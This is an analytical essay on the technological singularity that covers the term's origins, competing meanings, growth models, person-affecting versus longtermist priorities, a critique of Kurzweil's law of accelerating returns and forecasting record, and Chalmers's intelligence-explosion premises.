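# The technological singularity and the choice between far-future and present-day priorities

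## What the singularity hypothesis says, and the moral terms needed to judge it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become much more intelligent than people and human life changes drastically within a few years or decades. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that this will happen. Writers disagree about how quickly it would happen, and some allow decades. The philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks the hypothesis unlikely, takes it to mean years or months at the most, according to Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

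Whether the singularity hypothesis is true is a question about technology. Anyone who takes it seriously also faces the moral question of how it affects the ranking of good causes, because money and talent used to steer a transformation of the world cannot also be used to treat malaria. Discussions of both questions tend to go wrong early, because "singularity" has several meanings and because people who disagree about priorities often disagree about whose well-being counts.

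### Where the word came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on game theory and early electronic computing and died in 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Later writers often quote this as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's one-sentence summary of their conversation. Ulam does not make clear which of them supplied the word, and he does not mention thinking machines in the summary.

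The British statistician I. J. Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many people date to 1965, by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Its best-known passage, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile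 enough to tell them how to control it, a condition that some quotations omit.

Vinge made "singularity" the name for the idea. According to his own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first used the word in print in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Ten years later he gave the idea its standard form at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become intelligent, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought that von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would merely get more technical riches than it could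 absorb.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) described the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures the fabric of human history. He derived it from the law in his title, under which the rate of technological progress itself grows exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next.

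### Four claims under one name

By 2009 the word had collected so many meanings that Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, could list nine of them and mention critics who wanted to drop the term altogether. For the purpose of setting priorities, most of the confusion comes from four claims:

- Acceleration. Technological progress gets faster and faster, because better tools speed up the making of the next tools.
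- Intelligence explosion. Machines that design more capable successors leave human intelligence far behind.
- Unpredictability. Nobody can foresee what will happen once minds greater than ours shape events.
- Infinity. Some measurable quantity, such as knowledge or population, goes to infinity at a definite date.

Many people hold more than one of these claims, but accepting or rejecting one doesn't commit a person to doing the same with the rest. For each claim, somebody has held it while rejecting, or at least doing without, some of the others.

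Kurzweil is the clearest example of someone who wholeheartedly accepts acceleration. He acknowledges that some people think it impossible to see past the singularity, but replies that humans can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after it. He says progress will look infinitely fast to people with present-day minds, but is explicit that growth rates will stay finite. His view of the intelligence explosion is mixed. He expects minds to redesign themselves and speed up enormously, but denies that humanity will be left behind, because he thinks people will merge with their technology and the resulting civilisation will still be human.

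An intelligence explosion does not require a long history of acceleration. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, defends the likelihood of one without assuming that computer hardware will keep improving at its old pace, that technological trends are exponential, or that progress in AI is speeding up. The explosion would itself be an acceleration, but the argument for it rests on what a machine could do once it was good at designing machines. One can find that argument persuasive and still think Kurzweil's historical curves are worthless. Machines could even overtake people without any feedback. Sandberg describes a toy model, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line. If people are at 100 and a machine starts at 20 and gains five points a year, it draws level in sixteen years. Observers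 would probably call this sudden, because people are poor at noticing differences among minds well below their own level.

Vinge put unpredictability at the centre of his account of the singularity. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he had borrowed the word by analogy. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly. What lies past it is less knowable than what came before. This is a weaker claim than "absolutely unpredictable". The usual argument for the stronger claim is that predicting the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, requires playing chess as well as Deep Blue. That is true, but a mediocre player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Vinge himself made predictions at this more general level. He listed human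 extinction among the possible results, and thought that a transition lasting years would leave more room for hope than one lasting less than a hundred hours.

The purest example of the claim about infinity comes from a paper that doesn't involve intelligent machines. In 1960 the Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. As IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) recounts, they reasoned that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can grow at a faster rate. Their equation predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. During the 1970s and 1980s it forecast population better than many demographers did. From about 1993 the actual population fell below the equation's predictions, and the date has now passed without incident.

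Sandberg says that "few, if any" find infinity plausible as a forecast about technology. He complains that the word "singularity" has misled people into thinking that the whole subject involves a mathematical infinity and can therefore be dismissed as unphysical. That dismissal would be fair against von Foerster's equation taken literally, but it doesn't apply to Good's or Vinge's accounts.

The claims can also conflict. In an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, Yudkowsky (2007) separated modest from strong versions of acceleration, unpredictability and intelligence explosion. The modest versions support one another, but the strong ones tend to contradict one another. For example, somebody who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what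 superhuman minds will do, which is impossible if the strong unpredictability claim is true. They are also assuming that those minds will improve chips no faster than human engineers did, which contradicts the strong claim of an intelligence explosion.

People still use the word "singularity" as though it had one meaning. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk had posted much the same three days earlier. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said that humanity was only in the foothills. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, compares these remarks and finds that the speakers use the same vocabulary for different positions. Altman had been more guarded in a June 2025 essay, where he described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement (the feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI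 systems) and distinguished this from a system that rewrites its own code with no human involved. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objected that none of the executives had defined the term. He then tried several definitions, including growth beyond human control, a merger of people with machines and a future nobody can predict, and judged that the world had met none of them.

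The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the black-hole comparison differently. *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, in The Week, reports his remark that a person who falls in crosses the point of no return while everything still seems the same as before. This claim is about whether people would notice the singularity, and it could be true even if they could predict quite a lot. By 21 November, *Fortune* was running Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) under a summary line about AI driving change faster than humans can keep up. That line describes the singularity mostly as acceleration caused by AI, and a person could agree with it while doubting that any machine will ever meet Good's definition.

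### Linear, exponential, double exponential, hyperbolic

Much of the argument depends on how fast something grows, and the names for different kinds of growth are easy to confuse. For instance, UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) calls von Foerster's curve exponential, although his curve reaches infinity at a finite date and an exponential curve never does.

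Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In double exponential growth, the exponential rate grows exponentially, so a quantity that doubles once in the first year might double twice in the second and four times in the third. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is proportional to the quantity, so something twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The table gives an invented example of each, starting from 1.

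| Year | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2,147,483,648 | no finite value |

The hyperbolic column is the slowest of the four for three years and only catches up with the straight line in year 4. But its first doubling takes two and a half years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take exactly five years in total. At 4.99 years the value is 500. The double exponential column looks far more alarming for most of the period, but its value is finite in every row and would remain finite however long the table continued. Kurzweil claims that technology grows double exponentially, which is why he can speak of a singularity and deny that anything becomes infinite.

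Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, make the same distinction in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Of the kinds of growth they discuss, only hyperbolic growth produces an actual singularity, although people now use the word for any very rapid rise in machine intelligence. They think recursive self-improvement could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, since better AI would speed up the research that improves AI. But they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. In finite systems, some limit usually slows growth well before the critical date, and the curve becomes S-shaped.

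A model with an infinity in it can still be useful. Sandberg points out that such a model can fit the present and the near future well, and that the infinity then marks roughly where some change of regime must come. Von Foerster's equation roughly followed this pattern. It described two thousand years of population, kept up with the demographers for two more decades, and failed when birth rates fell. It could not be used to predict what the change would be.

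### Whose well-being counts

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, with everyone's well-being counting equally. It is a form of consequentialism, the view that only an act's outcomes determine whether it is right. Since nobody knows outcomes in advance, utilitarians usually multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the act's expected value. By this measure, a one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred people counts the same as saving ten for certain.

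The definition leaves open whose well-being counts toward the total. On the impersonal view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including that of people who would otherwise never exist. The person-affecting view judges an act by how it affects particular people, and the version that concerns present priorities counts only people who already exist. Never being born does not make a person worse off, because no such person exists.

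Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two projects. One would cure a disease that will otherwise kill a million people now living. The other would lower the chance that humanity soon dies out by one in 100,000. Suppose also that every life is equally good and that neither project has side effects. About eight billion people are alive, so the second project saves 80,000 of them in expectation. On the person-affecting view, that is its only benefit, so the cure does more than twelve times as much good. On the impersonal view, the people who would live later count as well. If survival would lead to a trillion future lives, an invented figure that is modest by the standards of this literature, the second project adds ten million lives in expectation and does about ten times as much good as the cure.

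So the two views give opposite answers, and no further fact about the disease would settle the matter. But if the second project lowered the chance of extinction by one in 1,000, it would save eight million living people in expectation and would be the better choice on the person-affecting view too. With these figures, the second project is better on that view whenever it lowers the chance by more than one in 8,000. Somebody who cares nothing for unborn generations can therefore still put preventing extinction first, if the danger is near and large enough and money can reduce it.

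An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss could occur even if people survive, for example under a permanent worldwide tyranny. The impersonal view counts all the losses to later generations from such a disaster, while the person-affecting view counts only the effects on people now alive, which might be large or small.

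Longtermism is the view that making the long-run future go well is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the view that this is the most important consideration in our most important decisions. Longtermists usually argue from numbers like the trillion above, though they have other arguments. Present-focused priorities are based on the needs of people who are alive now or soon will be, and include reducing poverty, disease, injustice and the harms of existing technology.

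Whether someone is a longtermist depends only partly on whether she holds the impersonal or the person-affecting view. A person who accepts the impersonal view may still fund the cure because she doubts that any grant can shift the odds of extinction by a knowable amount. Another may think that the badly off have claims of justice that a larger total elsewhere cannot outweigh, in which case the question cannot be decided by comparing totals. Some people also distrust expected value when the probabilities are very small. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson illustrates this problem with £1,500, in an outline that appears alongside Harris's. The money can buy mosquito nets and in all likelihood save a life, or it can go to a project that hopes to simulate brains on computers and so let valuable life continue indefinitely.

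### Where the hypothesis enters

The four claims in the singularity hypothesis change different inputs to a choice like the foundation's. Acceleration alone implies nothing about extinction. If anything, it suggests that later generations will be richer and better equipped than ours, which is some reason to help people who are poor today. But Harris notes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky have used the idea of an intelligence explosion to argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. If they are right, the probability in the second project might be large enough to change the choice even on the person-affecting view.

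Unpredictability weakens the case for far-future grants. If nobody can foresee anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can tell which grants would improve it, and the trillion future lives give no guidance. Vinge held a milder view. He thought that people were free to set the initial conditions, but that it might not be clear "what the right guiding nudge really is". The foundation's calculations come out the same whether machine intelligence grows to infinity or stops at some enormous but finite level. This leaves the question of which priorities depend on the singularity hypothesis, and on which version of it.

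## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Acceleration has the longest historical record to test it against of the four claims in the singularity hypothesis, and Kurzweil bases his forecasts on that record. Extrapolating from it gives an approximate date for the transformation only if his law is right and whatever sped up technology in the last century keeps speeding it up in this one.

### The argument of the 2001 essay

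Kurzweil introduces the law as a list of observations about evolution in general. They amount to an argument with four premises:

- Evolution feeds its results back into its methods. Each stage provides better tools for producing the next one, so progress speeds up exponentially.
- Success draws in resources. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more into improving it, which adds a second exponential to the first.
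- Every particular method eventually runs out, but another then replaces it and growth continues.
- Technology is an evolutionary process, and in fact a continuation of biological evolution.

He concludes that technological progress is double exponential.

Kurzweil calls a particular method a "paradigm". His best-known example is Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore of Intel that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months. Kurzweil accepts that any single paradigm follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, becomes very fast, then levels off. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. His own law concerns the whole series of S-curves, which he thinks produces continuing exponential growth because each new paradigm starts growing as the old one levels off.

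A common objection is that exponential growth always exhausts something, as when rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that hardly run short: the order it has already built up, which supplies the tools, and the variety of its surroundings, which supplies new options. He admits that there is a physical limit on how much computing matter and energy can support. In 2001 he thought this limit would become an issue "within a couple of centuries". By 2010, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he expected computing to reach it late in the 21st century, though he didn't think it very limiting.

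Kurzweil offers two kinds of evidence, one of which is a list of milestones. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a paradigm shift took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years.

Kurzweil's other evidence is a graph of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It is much better evidence because it measures something definite, the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical devices of the kind used in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last. Kurzweil found that the points curved upward on a scale where steady exponential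 growth makes a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

In the essay's most quoted sentence, Kurzweil predicts that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when he was writing. He also predicts 100 years of progress, by the same measure, in the 25 years after the essay. Both figures come from his estimate that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade.

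Getting these figures requires assuming that the rate is twice today's throughout the first decade, four times today's throughout the second, and so on. The first decade then produces 20 years of progress and the second produces 40. Half of the third decade, at eight times today's rate, adds another 40, which makes 100 years of progress in 25. Ten decades produce 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress.

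But a rate that starts at today's level and doubles over ten years only reaches double at the end of the decade. If it climbs smoothly, the progress made after T years, measured in years at today's rate, is (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1). This gives about 67 years of progress after 25 years and about 14,800 after a century, and it takes nearly 30 years to make a hundred years of progress. The correction is small relative to the claim, and Kurzweil could accept it without giving up anything he cares about.

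The unit is a bigger problem, because a "year of progress at today's rate" needs some quantity that technology produced in 2000 and will produce more of later. Kurzweil equates the overall rate of progress with the rate of paradigm shifts, so his unit is however much of a paradigm shift happened in 2000. Nobody has a procedure for counting paradigm shifts. If a shift took three years in 2000 and the time halves every decade, a shift in 2100 will take about a day, and one in 1900 would have taken about 3,000 years. But Kurzweil says that a century or two was enough by the year 1000. He avoids this contradiction by saying only that the rate is "currently" doubling every decade, and he believes it used to double more slowly. In that case the ten-year doubling began recently, and the essay contains no series of measurements that establishes it.

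Computing speed is at least measurable, and Kurzweil fits a formula to it. The calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y are

10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11).

If a year of progress is defined as the number of doublings the formula gives for the year 2000, about 0.83, then the twenty-first century's 163 doublings amount to just under 200 years of progress. If one instead counts the calculations per second added, the century contains around 10^49 years of progress. The same curve can therefore give almost any figure, depending on how progress is measured, but Kurzweil's 20,000 years doesn't come from this curve. The rate behind his figure doubles every ten years, whereas the exponential rate in the formula takes about 57 years to double.

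### Why the model never reaches infinity

The essay includes a small mathematical model of how better computers lead to better computers. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to V. Put together, the two assumptions say that knowledge grows in proportion to itself:

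dW/dt = kW.

The solution is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. So the feedback from tools to better tools, which is the heart of the law as most people understand it, does not make the growth rate rise. To match the upward curve of his graph, Kurzweil adds the money spent on computation, N, and assumes that it grows exponentially too. Then

dW/dt = kNW.

The growth rate at any moment is now kN, so it rises exponentially along with spending, and the solution is a double exponential. (Kurzweil makes an algebra mistake here. The formula he derives grows as a constant raised to the power of t², which is faster than any exponential but much slower than a double exponential. The fitted formula above is a true double exponential.) In this model, all of the extra acceleration comes from the growing budget. If spending stopped growing, computing would return to a constant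 doubling time.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives a general test for whether a growth curve reaches infinity in finite time. The test applies when the speed at which some capability A grows depends only on its present level, so that dA/dt = f(A). The time needed for each small step in A is the size of the step divided by the speed, and adding up these times from the present level to infinity gives the total time. If the total is finite, the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. This happens when f(A) is A² or any other power of A above one. When f(A) = A log A, growth is double exponential and the total is infinite, so the curve never reaches infinity. The gap between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity is narrow, since replacing log A with log A raised to any power above one makes the total finite again.

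Kurzweil's model has no mathematical singularity because it assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge. He calls this assumption conservative and says that innovations actually multiply one another's effects. If each new piece of knowledge multiplied computing power by a fixed factor, and everything else stayed the same, his equations would reach infinity at a finite date. Most people would take that infinity as a sign that the equations had stopped describing anything real.

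Kurzweil does not use "singularity" to mean an infinity. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), his reply to a critical essay by the writer Kevin Kelly, he explained that the metaphor refers "to the event horizon surrounding a black hole", where density is finite but an outsider has trouble seeing further. His reason, given in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), is that "exponential growth does not imply infinity".

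### Milestones, S-curves and supersonic aircraft

The list of milestones proves very little, because whoever draws it up chooses the events. Suppose someone picks one great event from about a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap will be a tenth of the one before, whatever happened in history. People do choose roughly this way, since they know recent events in detail and remember only the largest of the old ones. A historian who made such a list in 1900 would have found the gaps shrinking toward 1900. doc.surf's *technological singularity* lists the physicist Theodore Modis and Gordon Moore among the hypothesis's prominent critics.

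This objection doesn't apply to the 49 machines, although Kurzweil chose those too. For the machines, the doubtful assumption is that a new paradigm will take over when the old one runs out. As Ord notes, exponential growth often turns out to have been the beginning of a larger S-curve, and this is hard to tell during the steep part. Kurzweil answers that computing has already changed paradigm four times without slowing down. In 2010 he added that when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, demand for faster machines pushed researchers to find something else. This explains well why people look for a successor, but it doesn't guarantee that physics will allow one when it is needed, and four cases from a single industry are a small sample to base a law on.

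Other industries have supplied counterexamples. Aircraft speeds rose rapidly for the first six decades of the twentieth century, but the speed record for crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since Concorde retired in 2003. On Kurzweil's account, cost-effectiveness should have kept improving, which weakens the reply that airlines gave up speed because it didn't pay. Flying has, however, become much safer.

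Kurzweil has responded to such cases by narrowing the law. In 2001 he wrote that it "applies to all of technology". Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, restricts it to information technologies and makes fun of people who ask why razors have not gone from four blades to eight. The restriction is sensible, because storing or transmitting a bit takes almost no material, so its price can fall a long way. But the narrower law no longer covers most of what people need. To extend it again, Kurzweil argues that other fields are turning into information technologies one after another, and that medicine did so when researchers sequenced the genome. Sequencing has followed the pattern. By Kurzweil's 2024 figures, its price fell by about 99.997 per cent in less than two decades, faster than the price of computing. Cures may not get cheaper nearly as fast, because drugs must still be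 tested in people, whose bodies take time to respond.

### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's dates in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review*. They didn't dispute that computers would keep getting faster. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045.

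Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". They argued that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because every closer look reveals more variation (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). They therefore thought Kurzweil's timetable would need a "massive acceleration" in brain science (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*). They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but expected it to take a very long time.

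Discoveries provide better tools, as Kurzweil says, but they also use up the easier problems, and his model leaves out this second effect. If that effect made knowledge, W, grow at a rate proportional to, say, the square root of W rather than W itself, then with constant spending knowledge would grow only as the square of time, not exponentially. With exponentially growing spending, knowledge would grow exponentially instead of at the double exponential rate in his model.

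Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only the 2001 essay. His more substantial argument is that the brain's basic design cannot be as complicated as its finished wiring, because the genome, which contains the instructions for growing a brain, is a fairly small file by the standards of modern software. But a genome does nothing without a cell to read it and a body and environment for the brain to develop in, and anyone running the instructions on a computer would have to supply all of that as well. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil had also relied on better scanners and drawn an encouraging comparison with the human genome project, which critics expected to take thousands of years and which finished slightly early. But reading out a sequence is a much better-defined job than explaining how something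 works, and even a perfect scan of a brain would leave most of its workings unexplained.

AI developers mostly built their systems from scratch instead of copying the brain, so slow progress in brain science did not hold them up much. This counts against the way Allen and Greaves applied their argument, though the brake they described may also operate in AI research. It only partly vindicates Kurzweil. In his 2001 essay he called copying the brain the "most compelling scenario", but he also described training large neural networks to read the world's books and journals, and expected computers to manage this by the 2010s. He never disagreed with Allen's starting point, since he wrote in the same essay that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient".

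### Computing per dollar since 2001

Kurzweil's 2001 double-exponential formula implies that the computing power a dollar buys should have grown about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, with the doubling time falling from a little over a year to about eleven months.

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil reports that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 11,200-fold since 2005. That is an enormous increase, but only about one-twentieth of what the formula implies. He gives the current doubling time as about sixteen months, which is consistent with the 11,200-fold increase. He also says that a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959. Dividing this by 11,200 gives the growth from 1959 to 2005, and from that the average rate for those years.

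| Period | Time for computing per dollar to double | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 years | Kurzweil, 2001 |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years | Kurzweil, 2001 |
| Around 2000 | 1 year | Kurzweil, 2001 |
| 1959–2005 | about 20 months | calculated from Kurzweil, 2024 |
| 2005–2023 | about 16 months | Kurzweil, 2024 |

The 2024 figures are consistent with a mild acceleration, from a doubling every 20 months to one every 16, but not with the claim that computing had already reached a doubling every year by 2000 and was still speeding up. Kurzweil's descriptions have changed accordingly. In 2010 he was still writing of "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential growth" in a graph that ran to 2008. He describes the 2024 graph, which covers 1939 to 2023, as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means plain exponential growth. Part of the change comes from leaving out the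 mechanical calculators of the early twentieth century, whose slow improvement caused much of the old curve's upward bend.

These figures come from the law's chief advocate, who uses the best machine of each period, so they are unlikely to understate the growth. They support exponential growth lasting more than eighty years, which few technologies can match, but the second exponential, a rise in the growth rate itself, has mostly disappeared. A complexity brake would also produce a straight line on a logarithmic scale if the industry had offset it by spending exponentially more, although the line alone can't show that this is the cause.

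Kurzweil's most concrete hardware forecast was that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain. He put this at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The values in his 2024 graph stay below a trillion calculations per second for one dollar, so $1,000 bought less than 10^15, or under a twentieth of a brain. But from the year 2000 onward, the 2001 projections switch to counting the simpler operations of neural networks, which Kurzweil took to be at least a hundred times cheaper. With the full discount, one can say the forecast came true. Kurzweil would add that it hardly matters, because a thousandfold error about the brain delays his dates by only about nine years. But that assumes double exponential growth, and with a doubling every sixteen months the delay would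 be more than thirteen years.

### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Kurzweil often points to his record as a reason to trust the law. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He graded the first list himself in 2010. Of 147 predictions, he counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 per cent success rate that he and his admirers quote.

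Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and counted this as true because people wore iPods pinned to their shirts. The predictions he graded "essentially correct" had not come true by the end of 2009, but he expected them to within a few years, and argued that this was good enough because he had made predictions for decades rather than for particular years. AI for Good, a United Nations platform, later quoted him as saying that 86 per cent "were correct to the year", which contradicts his own grading.

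Stuart Armstrong, who has studied the reliability of AI predictions, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked independent volunteers to grade them as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, reports that nine assessors gave 42 per cent of their marks as true or weakly true and 46 per cent as false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, at 30 and 57 per cent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

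Some of the gap comes from how each man divided up the text. If one mistaken idea runs through four sentences, Armstrong's method can record four misses where Kurzweil sees one. Splitting can also help Kurzweil. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first half false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half the marks for predicting that local roads would change little. The 42 per cent score is hard to interpret because there is no agreed figure for what a well-informed person would have scored by guessing. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, given how specific many of the predictions were.

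Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019, and 34 assessors made about 3,000 judgements on 105 statements. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructed them to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so that "People will breath oxygen" would count as true, and to disregard any changes caused by Covid. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results: 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecidable, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. (Rounding takes the total to 101.) Five predictions were rejected outright by every assessor who marked them. All five were about convincing virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye. Kurzweil's most successful predictions included the forecast that privacy would remain a major political issue despite nearly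 unbreakable encryption.

Kurzweil's predictions were right about half the time over ten years, but only about a quarter of the time over twenty. Some of the failed predictions may have come true late. Speech recognition and machine translation became good enough for everyday use some years after he expected. But a forecaster whose errors are mostly about timing is a poor guide to the date of a singularity, even if he is good at predicting which technologies will arrive.

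In Kurzweil's defence, these lists don't test the law directly. The law concerns price and capacity, and Kurzweil says that nobody can predict which projects, companies or standards will succeed. Many of his failed predictions were about products that people could have built but didn't want, or didn't want yet. But the singularity he describes consists of people adopting devices and their lives changing, and these events can fail to happen on time even if the smooth trends in price and capacity continue.

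### The dates he keeps

In 2024 Kurzweil kept his main dates. He still expects AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, as he has since 1999, and still puts the singularity around 2045. In the test, a machine must converse by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under stricter rules than usual. The 2029 date now looks much less eccentric than it did. Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machines around 2060, and notes that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his date. The consensus later went as low as 2026, which made his forecast slower than the site's.

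At the end of 2026, Kurzweil's forecast date for passing the Turing test is three years away and his date for the singularity is nineteen years away. The later date depends much more heavily on the curve. He expects that by 2045 people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by merging with AI. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every sixteen months, it grows about 90,000-fold between 2023 and 2045. So even if $1,000 did buy one brain's worth of computing in 2023, it would buy about 90,000 brains' worth in 2045. The rest of the increase would have to come from larger budgets, better software, or the self-improving AI that he expects in the 2030s.

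## The argument that machines will design ever better machines

Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends partly on self-improving AI, because the hardware growth he projects would not produce a singularity by then on its own. Other writers rest the whole singularity hypothesis on self-improving AI. Their argument requires only a feedback loop in AI research, not a general law about the history of technology. Whether the loop leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much each cycle improves AI and how long each cycle takes.

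### Good's inference and Chalmers's premises

Good believed that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed, but he described only one round of machine design. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explained how the process would continue. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design a better machine than any that people can design, and therefore a better machine than itself, since people designed it. The same reasoning applies to the second machine and its successor.

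This gives an endless series of improvements, but their total may still be limited. Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence allows only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains would continue forever but add up to no more than about 21 per cent. Good's inference therefore needs a further claim about the size of the gains.

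Chalmers sets out the argument as three premises:

- There will be human-level AI before long.
- If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
- If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will soon be superintelligence, which he defines as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon" he means within decades. All three premises also depend on nothing stopping intelligent beings from using their abilities. A war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build such machines might stop them. His timetable is much looser than Kurzweil's or Vinge's. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

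Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it faster. Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman pointed out a weakness in the argument from evolution. Intelligence may have needed extraordinary luck to evolve, and only planets where it did evolve would have anyone to draw conclusions from it. In a second paper with the same main title, *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on the first and accepted that it was probably best to give evolution a secondary role.

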